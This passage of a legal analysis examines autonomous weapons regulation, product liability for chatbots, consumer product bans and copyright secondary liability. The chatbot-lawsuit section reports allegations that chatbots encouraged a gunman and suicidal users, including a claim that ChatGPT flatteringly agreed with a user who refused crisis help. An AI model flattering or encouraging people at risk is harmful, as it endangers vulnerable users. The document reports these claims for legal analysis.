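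The US government takes a similar view. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon finds no rule that specifically prohibits autonomy in weapons. Russia agrees and adds that the technology might reduce the harm of war. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new preventive bans and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

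Schmitt is surely right about the two narrower tests. His examples are realistic, and for decades navies have fitted warships with guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A ban on autonomy itself would cover those guns, even though they protect sailors and rarely endanger anyone else.

His argument is harder to apply to weapons that target people. Suppose an army places an autonomous gun on a fenced strip of border that no civilian can enter. An enemy soldier on the strip drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the gun fires because it recognises only a human shape. Keeping civilians away does not protect him, since a soldier can surrender anywhere. A defender of the gun could reasonably reply that artillery crews often cannot see whether anyone is surrendering either, and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful in itself. But an artillery crew fires at a position it has reason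 to think the enemy is defending, whereas the gun may wait for days and then shoot whoever appears, so it will more often encounter people who have surrendered. How often it shoots them depends on where the army puts it and how well it recognises surrender. The case for a ban therefore depends partly on a prediction about what the machines will be able to do.

### Whether the first tier is empty

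Critics can object that the first tier repeats existing law. If no use of a weapon is lawful, the law already forbids using it, so another rule against its use adds nothing. Türkiye's statement supports this objection, and the ICRC itself worried in August that without its additions the text would "merely restate" IHL. Read literally, the first tier would also cover very few weapons, because a maker can nearly always name somewhere its weapon could be used lawfully, such as an empty stretch of sea.

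Supporters can reply that the first tier imposes duties before any attack. A country that built the heat-seeking drone solely to release over an enemy's towns, stored a thousand of them and never launched one would have broken no rule on conducting attacks. Article 36 requires a review but binds only members of the protocol. If the parties made clause III(4) binding and read it as a normal-use test, the country would break the law by building the first drone, and a seller would break it by exporting one.

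This partly answers the objection. Deleting design and development weakened the answer, because a ban that starts at manufacture comes after engineers have spent years on the weapon. Human Rights Watch does not count the clause on manufacture and transfer among the losses. But each government would still judge its own weapons, and the December text only encouraged states to share review practices voluntarily.

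The ICRC's ban would be easier to check. An inspector can tell from the design whether a weapon's software looks for people, much as one can tell whether a laser was designed to blind. Nobody needs to decide first whether every possible use would be illegal. Austria told the September meeting that a protocol should "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and banning a named category would do that better than referring generally to IHL. However, the ban would also forbid the gun on the border strip in cases where its use would have been lawful.

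### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 voting members of the Convention, about 55 percent of its 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, a looser measure. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, according to the legal news service JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governed the technology and raised procedural objections.

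*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone, although the Convention's full title contains almost the same phrase.

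The members agreed on a mandate for the expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The two-tier idea remains in the September report, but the mandate's wording, as Løvold describes it, does not commit the drafters to any ban.

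Some states may now negotiate a separate treaty. In den Bosch warned in March of a breakaway treaty if the talks failed, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The Ottawa Convention began in a similar way. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's ban without the consent of the United States or Russia, but it would not bind them, and its members could leave, as five have left the Ottawa Convention.

### Language models that recommend targets

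Some military AI helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to InternetUA. "Identify" could mean anything from summarising intelligence reports for officers who then drew up the list themselves to proposing a list that officers approved.

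The number of people who checked the list matters because checking takes time. One officer checking 1,000 targets in a day, without sleep, would have 86 seconds for each. Sixty officers working round the clock would have 86 minutes per target, which might be enough to compare a recommendation with recent photographs. Without knowing that number, and what the people checking could see, it's impossible to tell whether their approval was a real safeguard.

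A chatbot that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the September definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. But the definition depends on what a system can do, so the same network of software and weapons might qualify if it could also attack with the approval step switched off, even while officers are still approving every strike.

Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, questions a change in wording between drafts. Earlier drafts covered weapons and "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean parts the weapon needs in order to work. The final version covers components "operating together", which the chair considered equivalent. Sari doubts this because, in a modern network, a sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may check it and another unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the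 next. Read literally, the new wording might cover equipment that merely could contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting, and so require an Article 36 review of things that are not weapons. He thinks it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

However, Article 36 does not depend on the UN definition. It covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and software that helps decide what to bomb can reasonably count as a means of warfare. A model that picks out a building from intelligence reports does a similar job to the targeting sensors that some states already review as part of a missile system, and its mistakes can kill the same people. There is a stronger case for reviewing this software than for reviewing the maps, telephones and filing cabinets that armies have always used to choose targets without legal review, because the software can rank buildings, and a commander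 in a hurry may accept a ranking without asking where it came from.

Reviewers should examine the whole AI system, including the intelligence the model receives, the instructions it follows and the screen on which officers see its suggestions. Reviewing Claude itself would make little sense, because it would pass the two narrower tests on its everyday uses alone and the reviewers would learn nothing about the bombing. By reviewing the whole system, they could measure how often it recommends a civilian building and how often officers catch the mistake. If 2 percent of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and officers caught half of the errors, ten wrong targets would remain. These figures are invented, and a reviewer would need the real ones.

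The lawyers would probably approve the system with conditions, such as a minimum time for checking each target and a limit on the age of the data. They would also have to repeat the review. Under Buchan's rule that a material change makes an existing weapon new, switching to a later model could require another review, and AI companies release new versions every few months.

These conditions now depend largely on national policy, because the September report dropped the human check on targets chosen by AI. The Pentagon's 2023 directive called for human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by the end of September. A developer can also set conditions by contract, though Anthropic's attempt led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

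## Defective design in product liability

Military lawyers review a weapon before an army adopts it, whereas courts usually consider a dangerous product after it has hurt someone and decide whether the manufacturer must pay. A claimant who wins normally gets money, and the company can keep selling the same design if it is willing to pay for future injuries. By contrast, an agency such as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can take a product off the market.

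American law recognises three kinds of product defect, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A manufacturing defect affects a particular unit, such as a ladder that left the factory without a bolt. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning. A design defect is present in every unit because the maker planned the product that way. Design defects are the hardest to identify, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained why in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983). A court can compare a badly made ladder with others from the same factory, but a badly designed ladder matches the others, so the court needs an outside standard.

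### The two tests

Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This was the main test in the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. They do not bind a court unless that court adopts them.

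The consumer expectations test suits simple failures, such as a lawnmower throwing its blade, which no buyer expects. It works less well for complicated products, because jurors may not have definite expectations of them, and for obvious dangers, because a buyer who can see that a machine has no guard can hardly claim to have expected one. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test in favour of weighing risk against utility. California uses both tests, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

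The best-known version of the *risk-utility test* is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998. Under it, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks by adopting a *reasonable alternative design*, and if omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose a company leaves out a safeguard that would cost $2 per user a year. Without it, each user has a 1.0-in-a-million chance each year of suffering a harm that a court would value at $5 million. With it, the chance is 0.2 in a million. The expected harm falls from $5 to $1 per user, so the safeguard saves $4 and costs $2, and leaving it out is a defect. In symbols, let c be the cost of the safeguard per user, p₀ and p₁ the chances of harm without and with it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving it out is a defect if

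c < (p₀ − p₁)L.

The cost c should include everything users lose. If users would also pay $3 a year to avoid the annoyance of the safeguard, c would be $5 and the company could leave it out.

The safeguard still leaves an expected harm of $1 per user. If the company has ten million users, about two will suffer the $5 million harm each year, and neither can win a design claim unless another improvement would have been worth its price. The court compares the available versions of the product with each other, whereas a regulator applying the no-adequate-safeguard test compares the risk of the best version with a fixed limit. A very dangerous product can therefore pass in court because nobody can make it safer at a reasonable price, while a nearly harmless one can fail because its maker left out a ten-cent guard.

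Real jurors seldom get such precise figures, and they must also decide whether the missing safeguard would have helped the particular victim. In the example, it would have saved eight victims in ten, so any victim can argue that it would probably have saved them. A safeguard that saved only four in ten would still be worth $2 per user, but no victim could use that statistic to show that it would probably have made a difference.

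### Condemning a whole category

Some claimants object to every version of a product. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, gives as examples cigarettes, cheap handguns and above-ground swimming pools, whose harms might outweigh their benefits even if nobody could make them safer. He counted three occasions on which American courts had accepted liability for a whole category of products, and legislatures overrode all three decisions.

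*O'Brien* shows how a design defect claim arises. In May 1974 Gary O'Brien, aged 23, arrived uninvited at a house in New Jersey and dived into an above-ground pool holding about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he struck his head. His expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but admitted that he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The manufacturer's expert said a slippery bottom protected divers because their arms would glide along it.

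The trial judge let the jurors consider only the warning. They put 85 percent of the fault on O'Brien, so he received nothing. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the jurors could have found that the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness even if no other lining existed. O'Brien might not have needed this theory, because the manufacturer's customer service manager had testified that the pattern pressed into the vinyl could have been deeper, which would probably have made the bottom less slippery.

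New Jersey's legislature narrowed the ruling in 1987. A manufacturer there can now generally defeat a design claim by showing that no practical alternative design existed, unless the product is egregiously unsafe and has little or no use.

The Restatement (Third) makes a similar exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs in comment e to section 2. A court may find such a design defective without any alternative if the danger is extreme and the usefulness negligible, so that no reasonable person who knew the facts would use the product or let a child use it. The comment's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A gun that fires water or ping-pong balls is a reasonable alternative if the product is defined as "toy guns", but no alternative can exist if it is defined as "realistic toy guns that fire hard pellets", because the buyer wants exactly the feature that injures people. The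 same problem arose with the strong magnets.

Toke wanted the Institute to delete this comment while it was still in draft. He argued that courts are badly placed to decide whether society should have cigarettes or trampolines at all, because a judge hears two parties argue about one injury, while a decision against the category affects millions of people who have no part in the case. He also feared that lawyers would use the exception whenever they could not find an alternative design, until little was left of the rule. Supporters of category liability reply that buyers often underestimate serious risks, and that makers who must pay for injuries will raise prices, which spreads the cost among users and reduces sales of the most dangerous goods.

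Toke is more persuasive about cigarettes than about toy guns that fire hard pellets, since a jury can recognise that a toy is nearly useless and very dangerous without settling a large question of social policy. Comment e is narrow enough to cover the toy and leave cigarettes to legislators. It is also too narrow to cover a general-purpose AI model, because the model's usefulness is not negligible. An app made only to produce fake nude pictures of real people would be a better candidate for liability under comment e.

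### Foreseeable misuse and warnings

Unlike an army, a pool manufacturer does not command the people who use its product, but product liability law still holds it responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The manufacturer of the New Jersey pool did not sell it for diving, but it had put a "DO NOT DIVE" decal on the outer wall, in letters about half an inch high. The decal is fairly good evidence that the manufacturer foresaw people diving.

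A warning may not cure a bad design, because many people will not read or obey it. Suppose the company in the numerical example prints a warning that costs nothing and lowers the chance of harm from 1.0 to 0.9 in a million. The $2 safeguard would lower the chance further, to 0.2 in a million, and save $3.50 in expected harm, so leaving it out is still a defect. Under the Restatement (Third), a maker that can reasonably design a danger out should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

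Judges disagree more when no safer design exists. Justice Schreiber, who dissented in part in *O'Brien*, would have found no design defect in a product with an adequate warning and no known alternative. The majority objected that manufacturers could then avoid liability with a warning label, however many people their products killed.

A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may well be true of one man, but OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and among that many people some are almost certainly planning violence. Carmakers also know that a few of their customers will rob banks, yet courts don't hold them liable for the getaway.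 One good reason is that no reasonable change to a car would prevent it. A chatbot maker's liability may depend largely on whether a feasible safeguard would have detected the planning and done something useful about it.

### The chatbot cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit of this kind against an AI company. She sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, and alleged that her son had died by suicide because of his conversations with the chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim.

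In May 2025 the judge let several claims proceed, including strict product liability. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service, and product liability covers only products. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes how she distinguished the way the chatbot operated, including its defaults and lack of safeguards, from the ideas it expressed. The company had also invoked the constitutional right to free speech. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

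Lawyers read the ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. That is the safer reading if "open" means that no higher court has ruled, since the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue. The parties then settled before anyone decided whether the design was defective, whether it caused the boy's death, or what a reasonable alternative would have been.

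California courts may answer some of these questions. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), which are listed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The design defects alleged in the petition are a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, and a tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

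The cases over ChatGPT have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman was approving the claimants' legal team in August 2026. He has not yet published a decision on whether ChatGPT is defective. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the judge in a separate federal case about two deaths refused in April to wait for the state courts.

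### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). This was not a product liability verdict, although people often discuss it as one. Before trial, the court had dismissed her four product liability claims because it considered social media platforms to be services and thought people used them too differently for either defect test to work.

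The jurors decided the case under negligence, which concerns how carefully the company behaved. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows how close negligence is to defective design. The jurors found that YouTube had been negligent in its "design or operation", that it knew or should have known the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that its warnings were inadequate. The claimant's lawyers had concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than on particular videos, partly to get around Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post.

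The strategy has worked so far. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the Section 230 defence on 9 June and refused a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, according to Huamani (2026) in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that a second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because Snap settled with two teenagers after jury selection began. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled.

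Other judges have let product claims continue. The federal judge handling similar cases examined platforms' features one by one and declined to call whole platforms products. A California judge let parents sue Snap over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users. SCOCAblog defends this approach by comparing it to a hammer, which is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture with it. The comparison works well for autoplay, which works the same way for everyone, but less well for a chatbot's answers, which differ with each user and are themselves the alleged cause of harm. But chatbot makers will find Section 230 harder to use as a defence, because no outside user wrote the answers. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) rates that defence as highly unlikely to succeed.

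The verdict did not ban anything, and $6 million is a small sum for these companies. In 2022 the large platforms together earned $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18. But thousands of similar suits are pending, and 2,000 verdicts of the same size would cost $12 billion. To avoid that, a company might well turn autoplay off for children.

### Naming a safer version of a trained model

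A claimant cannot show a court a better version of a language model's parameters the way an engineer in a lawnmower case can present a drawing of a better guard. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the makers of a generative AI system have no precise idea why it chooses certain words over others. If no programmer wrote the harmful sentence, it is hard to identify a decision that a more careful programmer would have made differently.

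A claimant can propose a safer design without explaining how the model works, because the product is the whole AI system and the company chooses most of what surrounds the model. The company can check ages, limit the length of conversations, switch off memory for children, show a crisis line, or use a second program to watch for signs of danger. For the section 2(b) comparison, the claimant needs only evidence that the system does less harm with the change than without it.

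A company's earlier releases can also be evidence that a safer design was possible. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, the plaintiff is the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. She alleges that in March 2024 ChatGPT appropriately urged her daughter to contact a crisis line and someone she trusted, but that after several updates it agreed with her when she said she did not want to call a crisis line. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. The complaint also says that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because of "overly agreeable responses". If so, the company could detect flattery and reduce it without knowing which parameters produced it. The mother is seeking damages and a court order to add safeguards, and such an order would work much like regulation.

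Safeguards can have large drawbacks, which belong in c. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's ten million users are in crisis, and a monitoring program spots 90 percent of them but also flags one in 200 of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 people in crisis and about 50,000 who are not. The false alarms hardly matter if a flag only puts a helpline number on the screen, but they matter a great deal if it ends the conversation or calls the police, and some people in real distress might then stop confiding in anything. These figures are invented, but the companies hold the real ones, and claimants can demand them before trial.

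The reply is weaker for open-weight models, where training the model to refuse dangerous requests is the main safeguard left to the developer. Under the Restatement (Second), the maker is liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change", so a developer would argue that anyone who removed the refusals had made a different product. A claimant could answer that the change was easy and foreseeable. The only alternative design might then be to host the model instead of publishing it, and a court would have to decide whether a hosted model is a safer version of the same product or a different product.

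### The European Union's directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles some questions that American judges are still deciding. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect a hobbyist who publishes a model but probably not every company that does.

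A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to the consumer expectations test than to section 2(b), and the claimant does not have to name an alternative design. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A better version does not by itself prove the older one defective, so a European claimant could not win merely by showing that a later chatbot was safer.

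The Directive also makes proof easier. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This helps a family that cannot explain how a neural network works, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

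A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates that the maker still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The company that hosts a chatbot therefore remains responsible for changes it makes after release, a responsibility that someone selling a kettle usually does not have.

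The new Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but a chatbot released earlier can come under the new rules if its maker later modifies it substantially. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company under the new rules until parliament enacts them.

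## Bans on products that also have acceptable uses

A ban, unlike an award of damages, takes a product away from everyone, including people who were using it safely. Legislators therefore often require an agency to show that milder measures would fail before it can ban a product.

### The American ban on lawn darts

Section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission ban a product if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. A standard is a rule about how a product performs, such as the limit on magnet strength, or about its warnings and instructions. Section 8 is therefore a no-adequate-safeguard test in which the safeguards are the standards the Commission could issue.

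The Consumer Product Safety Commission used this power in 1988 to ban lawn darts, which players threw at a target on the grass. A typical dart was about a foot long and weighed a quarter to half a pound, with a metal shaft at the front. The tip didn't look sharp, so parents often didn't realise that a falling dart could pierce a child's skull. The Commission estimated that emergency rooms treated about 670 lawn dart injuries a year, and that more than three quarters of those injured were under 15. At least three children had died since 1970.

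Lawn dart sales were between 1 and 1.5 million units a year. If sales were steady, roughly one emergency visit occurred for every 1,500 to 2,200 units sold, so nearly every game ended without an injury. Lawn darts would easily have passed the no-lawful-use and normal-use tests.

The government had already tried a milder ban, with an exemption designed to keep the darts away from children, but it did not work. In all 25 injury reports that recorded who was using the darts, children had been playing with them. The Commission considered new labels and limits on marketing but concluded that many children would still play with the darts. It also looked for a performance requirement that would separate dangerous darts from safe ones and decided that none was feasible. The later ban took little away from the public, since people could play other garden games. It covers only darts with elongated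 tips that are meant to land tip first, so companies can still sell throwing games with blunt pieces.

### The ban on one use of a shock device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban a medical device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if better labelling would not solve the problem. The agency does not need proof that the device has injured anyone. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Bans*, it has rarely used this power. It banned artificial hair fibres for scalp implants in 1983 and powdered medical gloves from 2017, in both cases for every use. In 2020 it banned an electric-shock device for one use but not for its other uses.

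The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom have blinded themselves or broken their own bones. For about a fifth of its patients, it used a device that shocks the skin when a patient self-injures or becomes aggressive. No other facility in the country used shocks for this purpose. Massachusetts allowed a patient to receive shocks only after clinicians certified that other treatments had failed and a state court approved the treatment.

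The FDA found that the shocks could cause pain, burns, panic and post-traumatic stress. The shocks sometimes stopped the behaviour at once, but the agency thought the evidence of a lasting effect was weak and that other treatments worked better. The FDA did not ban similar devices that help people quit smoking. A smoker normally controls the device and can switch it off, but many of the Center's patients could neither stop the shocks nor explain that the device was hurting them.

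The medical evidence was less one-sided than the rule suggests. Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, report that the FDA's expert panel was closely divided on a ban in 2014, though the panel agreed unanimously that existing treatments could not adequately help some of these patients. Gibbs was one of the Center's lawyers, so the account is not neutral.

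### Why the court struck the ban down

The Center and the parents of some patients challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled for them two to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), without deciding whether the FDA's medical judgment was right.

The case depended on two laws, one allowing the FDA to ban a device and another prohibiting it from interfering with a doctor's authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition. The majority held that shock devices were legally marketed because companies could still sell them to treat smoking, so the FDA could not stop doctors from using them to treat self-injury. If the FDA had banned the devices for every purpose, they would not have been legally marketed, and the protection for doctors would not have applied.

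The FDA replied that a "device" in this law means an object paired with a use, so a shock device used to treat self-injury is a different device from one used to treat smoking. The majority disagreed, noting that contact lenses are one device although they treat both nearsightedness and farsightedness. It also thought the FDA's reading would end doctors' long-standing freedom to use approved products "off-label", for conditions the agency has not approved them to treat.

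The FDA also argued that an agency with the power to ban a device completely must have the smaller power to ban one use of it. The majority answered that a greater power often does not include a lesser one. For example, a state may choose whether to elect its judges, but if it holds elections, it cannot stop candidates from telling voters their views.

Chief Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, imagined a device that is dangerous and nearly useless for one condition but safe and very effective for another. Under the majority's ruling, the FDA would have to ban the device for both conditions or allow it for both. He also noted that the FDA already regulates some devices by use. For example, it puts certain devices that stimulate the brain with electricity in a stricter class when they treat depression than when they treat insomnia.

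The majority's rule can lead to a loss even when the agency is perfectly informed. Let a be the net harm from the bad use and b the net benefit from the good one. A complete ban gives up b, and no ban means accepting a, so the agency can at best limit the loss to the smaller of the two. A ban on the bad use alone would avoid both losses if people obeyed it.

Srinivasan had the stronger policy argument, but the majority's reading of the text was reasonable, and he accepted that it was permissible. He would have upheld the rule because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency in the FDA's position today would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one.

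### What Congress and the FDA did next

The appeals court refused to rehear the case in November 2021, and in December 2022 Congress changed the law. The U.S. Code's *Banned devices* section now lets the FDA ban a device for "one or more intended uses". A device banned for one use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use, which removes the step the majority relied on.

Just before the change passed, Gibbs and Koblitz objected in *Doctoring the Law* (2022) that it would let the FDA control how doctors practise medicine, and that Congress was adding it to a spending bill without a hearing. The FDA could already take a device away from doctors entirely, so the power to ban only some of a device's uses is narrower. But the agency may use the new power more often, because a ban that spares the acceptable uses provokes less opposition.

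The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. Its *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) estimated the cost at about $4.6 million a year, mainly for patients who might have to move to another facility. The ban would cover devices already in use as well as new ones, but would still allow approved research. In May 2026, Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency expected to issue the final rule that month. The month ended without one, more than ten years after the first proposal. If the FDA does issue the rule, the Center can go to court again, this time to challenge the evidence, because judges must set aside a device ban that lacks "substantial evidence".

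If legislators wrote only about a thing, a regulator may therefore have the power to ban it but not to restrict its uses, even when a restriction would do less damage. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing the use into the ban. In 1988 Congress banned butyl nitrite, a chemical that people inhale for a high, but exempted commercial purposes other than making consumer products that people may inhale for its effects. A seller cannot avoid the ban by labelling a bottle as something else, because the exemption depends on how buyers may use the contents.

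### Substantial noninfringing uses

Courts have long had to decide when the maker of a copying machine is liable for copyright infringement by its customers. In the 1970s the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners were taping films and programmes from television. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted five to four against Sony. Justice O'Connor then changed her mind, and Sony won by the same margin in 1984.

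The Court borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce even if some buyers use it to infringe a patent. It held that a recorder could be sold if it was merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because people mostly taped programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. Some broadcasters didn't object to the taping. Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme, testified that he was glad families could record it and watch together.

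This standard is close to the no-lawful-use test, and a maker can satisfy it fairly easily with evidence of one substantial lawful use, even if most customers break the law. It is less clear how large a use must be to count as substantial. Ochoa points out that the Court worded its standard in three different ways in three consecutive sentences.

The question reached the Supreme Court again in 2005, in a case film and music companies brought against Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed free file-sharing programs. The plaintiffs' evidence suggested that about 90 percent of the files on offer were copyrighted. Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion, compared the remaining 10 percent with the roughly 9 percent of Betamax recording that copyright owners had authorised, and thought it was enough lawful use. Justice Ginsburg, in another, did not think the evidence showed substantial lawful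 use. Two justices joined each opinion, and the other three took neither side.

All nine justices agreed that the software companies could be liable on another ground. Under the Court's *inducement* rule, someone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is responsible for the resulting infringement, however many lawful uses the product has. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-swapping service that courts had effectively shut down. They had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court added that the failure to filter would not have been enough by itself.

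Inducement requires proof of the maker's intent, which claimants usually look for in advertisements and internal emails. A careful company can easily avoid liability by never encouraging infringement. Careless or boastful companies are therefore more likely to be held liable than quiet ones whose products do the same harm.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the law further. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or its service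 is "tailored" to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is therefore not liable merely because it knows that particular customers infringe.

Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could disconnect them. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left open liability for knowingly helping an infringer. But she thought Cox knew too little, because a notice identifies a household's connection and not the person using it.

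A developer that publishes an AI model's parameters is in Sony's position, while one that hosts the model is closer to Cox. The host may know more than Cox did, because it can read what each account asks for. But if a similar rule applied to AI, a developer that had read a customer's plans for a fraud could keep serving him without becoming liable, provided it had not encouraged him. That would be a weak rule for dangerous uses. The weakness matters less in copyright law, because an illegally copied song rarely hurts anyone physically.

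### Primarily designed

Congress chose a much stricter rule for tools that defeat copy protection. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which it added in 1998, prohibits selling or distributing a tool that fits any one of three descriptions:

- it is "primarily designed or produced" to get round a technical lock on a copyrighted work;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
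- the seller markets it for that purpose.

The first description concerns design, the second resembles the normal-use test, and the third resembles inducement. A claimant needs to prove only one. Congress also covered parts of products, so a company cannot avoid the ban by putting a lock-breaking component inside a larger program.

The rule is stricter than Sony's mainly because the forbidden purpose is breaking the lock, not infringing copyright. In 2000 film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for distributing DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The defence argued that programmers had written it so that people could play their own discs on Linux computers. The trial judge held that this motive did not matter because the program's purpose was to remove the encryption, and an appeals court upheld his order in 2001. In 2004 another judge stopped 321 Studios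 from selling software for backing up DVDs, and considered the legality of customers' copies irrelevant. The software might well have survived under the Sony test, since many people presumably did make backups.

Courts have disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule. In 2004, an appeals court allowed Skylink to sell a universal remote control that bypassed the security code in another company's garage door openers. It held that the law covers only tools with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and that opening one's own garage door does not infringe copyright. A different appeals court rejected that requirement in 2010.

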